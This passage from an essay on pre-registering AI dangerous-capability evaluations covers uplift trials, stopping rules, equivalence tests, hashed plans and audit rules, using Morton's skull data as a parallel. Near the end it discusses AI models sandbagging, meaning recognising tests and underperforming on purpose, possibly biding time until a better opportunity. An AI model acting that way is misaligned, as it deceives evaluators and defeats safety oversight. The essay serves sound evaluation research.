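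They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, after trying it on earlier models. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model (one with the reviews and six with the diaries), six failed on Grok. Across all 20 models in the study, switching to the next model would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second, or about 73% in each. Real effects, which Thomas and colleagues created by resampling the diaries, survived the switch about as well as they survived a second measurement with the same model.

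The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the hacks may have been lucky results rather than prompts that reliably pushed models towards the wrong answer. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. If all the hacks had been lucky guesses, about 69% would have failed on the next model, which is close to the 73% observed. Pre-registration is meant to block lucky results, but the study provides less evidence about prompts carefully designed to mislead.

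The results for Grok also show why it matters to commit to a task and method in advance, as well as to wait for a new model. Five of the 22 combinations of task and method gave a false finding on Grok, and four of those five had not done so on the previous model. A researcher who waited for Grok and then searched the combinations without a prior commitment would have had five false findings to choose from.

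The protection may be weaker when a company tests its own models. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one provider's models at a time, the share of blocked hacks was still at least 50% for each provider, but this was based on very few cases. A developer can also test unfinished versions of its next model for months before release, so its plan would have to predate the first version on which anyone could run the test.

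### What a plan could have changed for Morton

Suppose Morton had left a sealed analysis plan with a colleague in 1839, when he published his first averages. The plan would have been of little use for the skulls in those averages, because he already knew their measurements. But at least 367 of the 623 skulls in his 1849 table had not been in the 1839 averages, and for these he would have been in the same position as Thomas and colleagues waiting for the next model.

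Morton's plan could have specified the filling, the number of shakes, two readings for each skull and the largest difference he would accept between them. Repeated readings would soon have shown how inconsistent measurements with seed were. The plan could not have made him press equally hard on every skull, and hiding a skull's origin from the person filling it would have been difficult if, as Morton believed, a practised eye could recognise it. His switch to lead shot improved accuracy more than any such instructions would have. A rigid plan would have prevented that switch, which is the critics' point about faulty plans. The sensible course would have been to switch to shot, report the switch and publish both readings for every skull he measured twice. That would have settled much of the later argument about whether he under-filled African skulls.

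A pre-registered plan would have helped most with deciding which skulls to include, where Morton treated the small-headed Peruvians differently from the Hindus, Egyptians and Fellahs. The table shows the averages from his 1849 figures, in cubic inches, if every skull counts equally and both groups follow the same inclusion rule.

| Rule | "Caucasian" | "American" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-headed peoples counted in both groups | 83.4 | 79.5 | 3.9 |
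| Small-headed peoples left out of both groups | 88.7 | 83.4 | 5.3 |
| Morton's printed averages | 92 | 79 | 13 |

Either rule is defensible, and with either the difference is less than half of what Morton printed. He could still have registered an uneven rule, since he knew from the 1839 readings which peoples had small skulls, but he would have had to defend it before he knew the new figures. Blind analysis would have been a stronger safeguard. A friend could have replaced the names of peoples and races with numbers, so that Morton decided how to treat small-headed peoples before he learned whose average his decision would lower. The friend would also have had to disguise the size of each group, because Morton would have recognized the Peruvians by their 155 skulls.

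A registered method of averaging would also have required Morton to calculate the difference between "Caucasians" and Africans that he only guessed at in 1849. If he had registered his 1839 ranking as a prediction, readers would have seen it fail for every group except the "Caucasians".

A registered plan could have exposed the weakness of Morton's conclusions about the races only if he had stated in it what result would count against them. He might have written, for example, that if a people he considered highly civilised turned out to have smaller skulls than one he considered backward, he would stop treating capacity as a sign of ability. The Egyptians and the Peruvians in his own table would then have counted against him. But registration would not have made him write this, and a plan that covered the shot, the exclusions and the averages would have looked complete without it. Reviewers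 of a registered report who shared Morton's views might have seen no need for it either. Others might have insisted on it, particularly Tiedemann, who would presumably also have asked for the spread within each group.

Even the best plan could not have made Morton's question valid. He could not have named an average that would disprove separate creation, because any averages would have been compatible with it.

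## Writing a pre-registration for a dangerous-capability evaluation

Two reporting standards for AI evaluations already list most of what a registered plan would need. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological question sets, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under one criterion, the developer must report which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether it chose them before or after the test. Under another, it must state what evidence could have "falsified" its conclusion and whether it registered that interpretation in advance. But STREAM grades only the report, so a developer can get full credit on this criterion by admitting that it registered nothing.

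Few developers have done even that much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It confirmed Stein-Perlman's complaint that none of the developers had said concretely what would change their conclusions.

The other standard covers AI evaluations of every kind. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers and drew up a framework that runs from the design of a test to its publication. It includes registering the design and settling the protocol, scoring and baselines before the run. Their online tool, however, collects only published information and leaves earlier commitments to separate registries. About 96.5% of the results it tracks lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat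 the test.

The table shows what a plan might contain for an imaginary, harmless trial. A developer wants to know how much its model helps people with no laboratory experience, and has decided that an uplift of 20 percentage points would call for stronger safeguards.

| Item | Entry in the example plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model raises novices' success rate by less than 20 percentage points |
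| Task | Grow a pure culture of baker's yeast from a mixed sample within five days |
| Model | One named snapshot, without training to refuse, unchanged throughout |
| Elicitation and stopping | Four hours' training in using the model; one analysis, after all 120 people finish |
| Comparison | 60 people with the model and a search engine, 60 with an AI-free search engine, assigned at random |
| Exclusions | Nobody; people who give up count as failures |
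| Scoring | Two microbiologists who do not know the groups; a third settles disagreements |
| Statistic | Difference between the success rates, with a 95% interval |
| Decision | Below, above or unresolved, with unresolved treated as above |
| Contrary evidence | A list of findings that would reopen the verdict |

### The claim, the task and the model

A precise claim stops a developer from changing what it was testing after it sees the results. If the plan mentions only "novices" and biology students gain a lot, the developer can reply that it meant people with no scientific education. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in a large trial for Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with four kinds of weapon. The researchers set a maximum level of education for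 each kind, and a minimum for every kind except nuclear. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a one-sentence template for the claim, with blanks for the population, the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. A developer can fill in every blank except the size of the effect before the trial starts.

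The plan also has to explain why success at the task would be evidence about the threat. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure at a substitute task is reassuring only if nobody could carry out the dangerous task without being able to do the substitute. Somebody who cannot keep yeast free of contamination would probably fail at harder laboratory work, but could pay a technician to do it. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare such assumptions, along with their assumptions about which threats they have covered and whether they have brought out the model's full ability. They argue that a developer who cannot justify these assumptions should not use the evaluation as evidence that the model is safe.

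Two trials published in February 2026 show how much an evaluation's result can depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete the steps for producing a harmless virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models and participants also differed between the trials, so the task may not explain the whole difference. But a developer that ran both kinds of trial without saying in advance which mattered more could cite whichever result suited it.

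Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest checking whether results on a substitute task predict results on similar tasks. Their example of a sufficient standard is that the substitute explains more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That is better than intuition, but a task could meet the standard and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

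Naming the model version prevents a developer from testing several snapshots and reporting only the most reassuring one. It also prevents the company from updating the model halfway through, which would give later participants a different model from earlier ones. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models from three companies. This suited their question of whether the AI tools of mid-2025 helped novices, but a developer deciding about one model needs a trial of that model. If it expects to release a later snapshot, it can write down how much better that snapshot would have to score on a quick test before the trial no longer counts.

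### How hard to try and when to stop

Without a fixed budget for elicitation, testers can stop improving their prompts as soon as the score suits them. The plan should therefore set a budget for effort, such as hours of work, number of attempts and computing power, regardless of the score. It can allow testers to fix obvious faults, such as a tool that crashes, as long as they do so on practice tasks.

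In an uplift trial, the participants elicit the model's capabilities, and they may do it badly. Zhang found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues in interviews that participants often underuse AI in such trials, for instance because they do not know they can show it photographs of their experiments. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so that the groups would differ only in their access to the models. Even so, a criminal with months to practise might learn to get much more out of a model than a volunteer does.

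A stopping rule matters because early results fluctuate. Suppose the true uplift is exactly 20 points. If the developer analyses the results once, there is a 2.5% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below 20, wrongly suggesting that the model is under the threshold. If the developer analyses them after each fifth of the participants and stops the first time the interval falls below 20, the chance rises to about 7%. Running new small trials until one gives the desired answer also makes a falsely reassuring result more likely, so the plan should state that any later trial will be combined with the first.

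Some evaluations look for a rare failure, such as a harmful answer that gets past the safeguards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that testers can calculate beforehand how many prompts they need for a result with no failures to be informative. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 prompts. If it does so once in a thousand, the testers need about 3,000 prompts to get below 5%. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, they would miss this one-in-a-thousand failure 59% of the time.

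### Comparison group, exclusions and scoring

The comparison group determines what uplift means. If its members can use last year's AI model, the new one will seem to add little, even if both are far more helpful than a search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic measure some of their thresholds against the tools of 2021 and 2023, so the comparison group in a test of those thresholds should have no modern AI. That is becoming difficult because search engines now give AI-written answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and afterwards asked participants about any other AI use. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

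Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether people add anything or merely pass on the model's answers. The condition could work for a written protocol, but it would not work for growing yeast unless the model can operate a laboratory.

Gupta and colleagues used a different third group, which first wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Of the other two groups, one had the model from the start and one never had it. For at least one kind of weapon, the two ways of using the model produced significant changes in opposite directions. A developer that had not decided in advance which comparison counted could have reported either a gain or a loss.

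Rules on exclusions prevent the same kind of choice. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed more than four of the 39 sessions. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Without the 25, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (*p* = 0.025). Hong and colleagues reported both results but based their main conclusions on all participants. Including everyone is usually safer, because a model may affect who gives up as well as who succeeds.

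The scoring format can also hide a difference between models. Reed and colleagues describe a set of virology questions on which o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had used the easier format before the test's designers published their recommended method, so there is no reason to suspect an ulterior motive. A plan that specified the format in advance would at least have prevented anyone from choosing it after seeing the results.

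Graders should not know which group a participant belonged to. Gupta and colleagues had two technical and two operational experts rate each attack plan without this information, and brought in another expert when two ratings differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale. Hiding the group is harder with written work than with yeast, because a grader may recognise a chatbot's prose.

### Percentage points or ratios

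Uplift can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the two can lead to opposite verdicts. In the laboratory trial, which had nine successes across both groups, the AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to 7 points, which rules out an uplift of 20 points. But the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of success.

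Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between different tasks, and they suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. If 20% of people can already do a task, a fivefold increase would require everyone with the model to succeed. If only 1% can do it, a rise to 20% would fall below a 20-point threshold. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating harm, since multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the number of extra successes. But when hardly anybody succeeds unaided, the threshold has to be much lower than 20 points.

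### Two analysts and one trial

Suppose that 12 of the 60 people without the model grow a pure culture of yeast, and 18 of the 60 with it. The success rates are 20% and 30%, so the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between repeated trials, is

*√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 60) = 0.079*

or 7.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −5 to 25.

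The interval includes both zero and 20, so one analyst could accurately report no significant uplift while another accurately reports that the trial has not ruled out the 20-point threshold. The estimate lies exactly halfway between the two values, so the data fit an uplift of 20 points about as well as they fit no uplift. A developer that hoped for reassurance could publish only the first analyst's conclusion without saying anything false.

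"No significant uplift" means only that the trial did not show a difference from zero, and small trials often miss large differences. If the model raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 60 people per group would miss the effect about three times in ten, and a trial with 20 per group would miss it about seven times in ten. So if a developer treats an insignificant result as evidence of safety, testing fewer people makes a reassuring result more likely.

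An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the starting assumption. The analyst begins by supposing that the uplift is at least 20 points and abandons that view only if the data make it implausible. The usual version tests for an effect that is too large in either direction, but here only the upper limit matters. The developer can apply it by checking where the interval lies:

| 95% interval | Verdict | Action |
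|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 20 points | Below | No extra safeguards needed |
| Entirely above 20 points | Above | Apply the safeguards |
| Includes 20 points | Unresolved | Apply the safeguards; a larger trial may follow |

The yeast trial is unresolved, so the developer applies the safeguards. The two analysts may still describe the result differently, but their wording no longer affects that decision.

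The developer can avoid an unresolved verdict by testing more people. How many it needs depends mostly on how close the true uplift is to the threshold. The table assumes that 20% of people succeed without the model.

| True uplift | People per group for a 90% chance of a "below" verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 points | about 85 |
| 5 points | about 160 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 15 points | about 1,630 |

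With 60 participants per group and a true uplift of 10 points, the trial had about a 25% chance of detecting the uplift. The developer could have known before recruiting anyone that the trial would probably be inconclusive.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If that uplift is 20 points, the trial needs about 130 people per group. But if the true uplift were 10 points, a trial of that size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of ruling out an uplift of 20. A plan should therefore state both the chance of detecting an uplift at the threshold and the chance of clearing a model whose uplift is well below it.

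Large trials are expensive. A laboratory trial with 390 people per group would be about five times the size of the one run by Hong and colleagues. That trial took eight weeks, and developers release new models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from cheaper tests and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. The prediction would need its own uncertainty interval, and it would be least reliable for a model unlike any that researchers had tested with people.

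### Which mistake costs more

Treating an unresolved result as above the threshold puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, whereas Gupta and colleagues put it on the claim that the model is dangerous. For their main criterion, they counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale's range, and appeared both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise a plan. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for each test stricter as the number of tests grows. Only the improvement for radiological weapons, one of the four kinds studied, met the criterion.

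Gupta and colleagues chose these rules beforehand, so the results could not influence them, but the rules make a finding of no uplift more likely. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, correcting for 20 tests lowers that chance to about 41%, and requiring the effect in a second comparison lowers it further. Failing to meet the criterion is therefore weak evidence that the uplift is small. Their closing advice is more cautious than the criterion. They recommend safeguards and a new test wherever a model exceeds even one of the secondary criteria, as the model they tested did for all four kinds of weapon. A plan should state clearly which of two such rules determines whether the model is released.

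The advice on uplift trials contains the same disagreement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance cut-off of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 5%, because false findings set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections, because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. At the 0.5% cut-off, a trial of 60 people per group would miss a true uplift of 20 points about two times in three.

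The two recommendations conflict less if the claim under test is that the uplift is below the threshold, because a strict cut-off then makes it harder to clear a dangerous model. If a model must come out below the threshold on every task to be cleared, adding tasks cannot raise the chance of wrongly clearing it, so no correction for using several tasks is needed.

How strict to be depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the uplift is at or above the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a danger, and *F* the cost of applying safeguards needlessly. Safeguards are worthwhile if

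*q × M > (1 − q) × F*

In the yeast trial, *q* is about 10% if every possible uplift seemed equally likely beforehand. Safeguards are then worthwhile if missing a danger would be more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. On the same assumption, a developer that insists on a 95% interval accepts only a 2.5% chance of being wrong when it clears a model, so it is acting as if the ratio were 39. That ratio seems low for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it is probably too high for a model that might help people cheat at homework. In the homework case, the developer could justify a narrower interval if it did so before seeing the data.

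Needless safeguards do block some harmless work in biology and security. And if developers apply safeguards whenever a trial is too small, their use is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. This problem had weakened Anthropic's case to governments and rivals. It is a good reason to have three verdicts rather than two. The developer takes the same precautions for "unresolved" as for "above", but without claiming to have shown a danger.

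### What would overturn the verdict

A trial can follow its plan exactly and still give a misleading result, so the developer should also list the evidence that would later overturn the verdict. For the yeast trial, it might promise to withdraw a "below" verdict if outside testers got much better results from the same model, if more than a tenth of the comparison group turned out to have used AI, or if most participants had hardly consulted the model. The developer should write a similar list for an "above" verdict, because otherwise the safeguards could never be lifted.

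When a developer relies on several tests, it needs a rule for combining them. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample rule under which a model moves to a higher level of concern if it meets at least three of five conditions:

- It beats the average human expert on two or more question sets.
- It gives novices an uplift of at least 30 percentage points.
- Red teamers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
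- Internal tests show a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that it needs stronger safeguards.

The rule is easy to check, but it ignores how far a model exceeds each limit. A model with an uplift of 80 points that let red teamers through every time would meet only two conditions if it did poorly on the others. Adding a second, much higher limit for each condition would fix this, if exceeding any one of them were enough. The five conditions also overlap, because the panel's vote will partly repeat the four results it has already seen. It would be better for the panel to vote before seeing the scores, or to judge something the tests leave out.

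### Where the experts come in

Many evaluators would object that no rule can replace expert judgement. For example, a score can't show whether a model's plans for an experiment are original or merely fluent. A rigid rule may also be wrong, and nobody knows yet how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but still recommend that they register an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. Developers could reinterpret this set as they learned more.

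A plan can go further without replacing judgement with a formula, by naming the judges, the questions they will answer, the material they will see and how they will settle disagreements. For the yeast trial, the developer might name five microbiologists, three from outside the company. Each would answer in writing, before talking to the others, whether the task fairly represented the threat, whether participants had made good use of the model, and whether the faults in their work would have stopped a determined person with more time. If two or more judges thought the trial had seriously understated the danger, a "below" verdict would become "unresolved". The judges could raise a verdict but not lower it, which limits the harm a company could do by choosing sympathetic ones.

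McCaslin and colleagues illustrate how this could work with an imaginary disagreement. Three of a safety team's eight members dispute the team's conclusion that a model is of medium risk. Three outside experts review the arguments and support the majority by two votes to one. The company's leaders hear both sides, keep the rating, and agree to extra monitoring and an earlier retest. An outsider who disagreed with the rating would at least know who held which view and what concessions the minority had won.

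Judges can still invent reasons after seeing the results. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses, for instance, grew from two to four between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The additions may be good reasons. A developer could check whether the experts would have thought so beforehand by showing them several sets of hypothetical results before the test and recording their verdict on each. One set might describe a model that has original ideas but misreports the literature, and another might describe a model that reports the literature accurately but plans badly. If the real results resembled one of these sets and the experts gave a different verdict, they would have to explain what had changed their minds.

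## Keeping, amending and checking the plan

A developer could publish the plan for a yeast trial in full, but not the plan for a real weapons evaluation. Publishing the second plan would show attackers which steps the developer thinks are hardest, and the plan might enter the training data of later models, which could then recognise the test. But a plan kept only in the developer's own files doesn't constrain the developer, because outsiders can't tell when the developer wrote it or whether anyone has changed it since.

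### A secret plan with a public fingerprint

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes store confidential plans for uplift studies. Only approved auditors could read the plans, and independent specialists would review the methods before the researchers collected any data. The review may be more useful than the storage, because a specialist who thinks a task poorly represents the real threat can object while the developer can still change the task. Where no suitable institute exists, an independent evaluator could take its place.

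A developer can also prove that a plan existed on a certain date, without showing it to anyone, by publishing its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string. When the developer later releases the plan, anybody can recompute the hash and compare it with the one published before the test.

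In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) used this method to test how well models reason about imaginary laws of physics. Before collecting any data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts into one file, recorded its hash and labelled that version in the project's change history. A program recomputes the hash at every edit, so an unrecorded change to the file causes an error. Another check stops the run if the provider supplies a model version other than the one Zhang specified.

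Someone who controls such a project could still replace the file, the hash and the label together and rewrite the history. On the day it completes the plan, the developer therefore has to give the hash to an outsider, such as an institute that keeps a public, dated list.

A hash can also reveal a secret if the plan is easy to guess. Suppose outsiders know the standard wording of a plan and lack only the cut-off, a whole number from 1 to 100. They can hash all 100 versions and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the plan before hashing it:

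*fingerprint = SHA-256(plan + random string)*

With a random string of 128 binary digits, outsiders would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ versions, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

Deleting one paragraph from the plan changes the hash of the whole file, so readers can't check a redacted copy against the original hash. The developer can avoid this by hashing each section separately, each with its own random string, and publishing a hash of the list of hashes. If the plan has ten sections and one describes a dangerous task, the developer later releases the other nine in full and only the hash of the tenth. Readers can then check the nine sections and confirm that the hidden one has not changed. The developer should release the sections containing the cut-off and the decision rule, since neither would help anyone build a weapon.

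Hashing is secure only if the mathematics behind it is sound. In December 2026 the White House discussed recent discoveries about cryptography with AI companies and repeated its view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Depositing a full copy of the plan as well would protect against any weakness later found in the hash function.

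### What a hash cannot prove

A hash shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the developer wrote it before seeing any results. A company could run a test privately in July, write a plan in August to fit the score, publish the hash, and repeat the test officially in September.

Such a preview can be useful even if the developer changes only the choice of tasks. Suppose there are four equally defensible sets of 100 tasks, and the model would solve half of all such tasks in the long run. Its scores on the four sets will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the lowest will be about 45% on average. If the developer registers that set and the model performs consistently, the official test will produce the same low score. With a cut-off of 50%, the developer could probably rule out the ability, even though the model would have about an even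 chance of reaching the cut-off on a fresh set.

An institute could prevent this by keeping the tasks itself and releasing them only after the developer has deposited its plan. The developer could also register the plan before the relevant snapshot exists, as Thomas and colleagues did when they waited for the next model. Otherwise, it can sign a statement listing every earlier run of the test on any snapshot. A signature doesn't prove that the list is complete, but a developer that leaves out a run will have signed a false statement.

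METR used something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" covering assumptions on which METR expected its own judgement to depend. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the evidence behind it. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

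A developer could also publish the hashes of five plans with different cut-offs and later reveal only the plan that suits the result. To stop this, the registry has to number every deposit and require the developer to account for each one, including plans for tests it never ran. This last rule matters because, as medical registries show, an abandoned trial can be as informative as a published one.

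### When models change faster than plans

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for auditing them. For example, SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, not counting preparation and analysis. Anthropic has found that stronger models are available by the time its long studies end.

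This is a serious objection to slow tests, but registration adds little to the delay because a team can reuse most of its plan for the next model. An eight-week trial goes out of date just as quickly without registration.

Saturation is harder to deal with. A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output that could not separate versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024. Tests of more dangerous abilities have saturated too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with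 noticeably less conviction.

A developer can specify in advance what happens when a test saturates. For example, once a model scores above 90%, the developer might stop counting the test as evidence of safety and move to a harder one named in the plan. If no harder test is ready, the verdict would be "unresolved". Without such a rule, a developer can drop the saturated test and fall back on judgement just when the evidence is worrying.

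Better elicitation can also show that an old verdict was wrong. Suppose a developer's cut-off is 40%, and last year's model scored 30% with last year's tools. This year's model scores 50% with better tools. If the developer reruns the old model with the new tools and it scores 45%, then the tools account for 15 points of the 20-point rise, and the old model should not have passed. Morton made this kind of comparison possible by measuring some skulls with both seed and shot. A developer that changes its method should likewise test at least one old snapshot with both methods, and reopen the old verdict if the new score is above the cut-off.

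A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that sandbagging would be difficult for Claude Opus 4 because the company had trained it hard to perform reliably. METR found too little information to support this argument. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, for instance, the model might still be able to sandbag on long ones. METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the motive, since a misaligned model might gain from seeming weak until it had a better opportunity.

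The plan can include checks for sandbagging. Testers could present each task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work, and use the higher score. If the two scores match, though, the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Testers could also train the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Pre-registration restricts testers' choices, but it cannot make a model try its best.

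### Dated amendments

If a registered plan turns out to be wrong, the developer should be able to correct it without hiding the original. Zhang's rule is to leave the old file in place, create a new version with its own hash and label, and note the change in any results that use the new version. Anthropic does something like this for its policy, keeping old versions on its website and marking the changes in most of the new ones. After a first year in which it missed some of its own requirements, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track compliance, and dated amendments provide both.

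An amendment should list the results the developer had already seen when it made the change. The rules for adding tests should differ from the rules for dropping them. If a model has to score below the threshold on every test, adding a test cannot make the model easier to clear, so a developer can safely add one at any time. Dropping a test can change a model's overall result from above the threshold to below it, so a decision to drop one should apply only from the next model onwards.

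For the current model, the developer should report the verdict under both the old and the amended plan and act on the stricter one. This raises the false-alarm rate. If each plan would wrongly flag a harmless model 10% of the time, and the errors were independent, at least one of them would flag it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The rate would be lower for plans that share most of their tests. The old plan should lapse after one model, because a developer that had to satisfy every plan it had ever written would soon be unable to clear any model.

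Some old plans will be too faulty to use, for example because the answer key is wrong. People who have not seen the scores should then decide how to fix the plan, as in a blind analysis. They could look at the question, the correct answer and the proposed change without knowing whether the change would raise or lower the model's score.

Outside reviews need version control too, because developers revise their reports in response to criticism. In the 2025 pilot, METR disclosed that an earlier draft of its review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review listed 9 and 3, and readers saw only that list. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) reviewed two dated versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. In May METR (2026) also published both its original and updated reviews of the section on automated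 research. In these cases readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

### Records that let others check the result

Later researchers could recalculate Morton's averages from his published readings and remeasure his skulls. The dispute about his seed measurements remains unsettled because most of the seed readings for African skulls are missing and nobody knows which of those skulls he borrowed. The records of an AI evaluation can likewise be complete enough for others to check the results, or too incomplete to settle a dispute.

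| Record | What a checker can do with it | Closest equivalent for Morton |
|---|---|---|
| Result for every task and attempt | Recalculate the score under other rules | Individual readings in the *Catalogue* |
| Transcripts of the model's work | See why it failed | Notes on how he filled each skull, which he did not leave |
| Stored snapshot, tasks and tools | Repeat the test | The skulls |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing the first kind of record by default, including the content of each task, the test conditions and the model's response. Every test already produces this data, but researchers routinely discard it after calculating the average. To show that sharing it is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 tasks from 444 models.

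A checker who sees only the average score can miss a mistake that changes the verdict. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the cut-off is 65%. A checker goes through the individual results and finds ten tasks with wrong answer keys, all of which the model was marked as failing. On the other 90 tasks, its score is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%, which is above the cut-off.

Publishing the tasks would help later models memorise them, and some tasks are too dangerous to publish. A developer could instead release a numbered list showing which tasks the model solved on each attempt, and give the tasks themselves to an institute. Readers could then recalculate averages and see how many attempts the model had, though only the institute could judge whether the tasks were good.

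Transcripts show whether a model lacked the ability, refused, ran out of time or had a tool crash. Checkers need not read them all, but they should choose the sample themselves. If 5% of transcripts contain a serious fault, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sample picked by the developer offers no such assurance. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR sample data from its alignment tests, an internal critique of the report and the evidence behind an earlier rule-out. This is far more than most outsiders see, but METR still saw only what the company supplied.

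To repeat a test, checkers need the same model snapshot, prompts and tools. The developer can publish a hash of the model's files so that checkers can confirm they have the version the developer tested. Checkers also need money to run the test, which may be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one METR investigation, into a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, used $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI paid for.

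### What laws and promises require

Existing rules mostly require developers to disclose how they assess risk. None in force clearly requires a developer to fix the tests, analysis and decision rule for a particular model before seeing its results.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fixed before results | Disclosed or checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | Thresholds in words | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
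| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Risk tiers or another standard of acceptable risk | Framework and model reports |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A general method for assessing thresholds | Framework and summaries of results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | No registered test plan | Framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing about particular tests | Outside audit of internal controls |
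| Bills in Congress | Not law | Would depend largely on a new regulator | Government evaluation |

Anthropic promises more outside review than the laws require. Reviewers receive a Risk Report with almost nothing redacted within a week of its going to the board, and have 30 days to comment. They assess the evidence and the reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether Anthropic's redactions in the public version were fair. They may criticize the company publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But they start with a finished report, so they can't tell from it which analyses Anthropic had planned. In 2025 METR recommended that the company at least identify which evidence would have changed its conclusion if it had come out differently.

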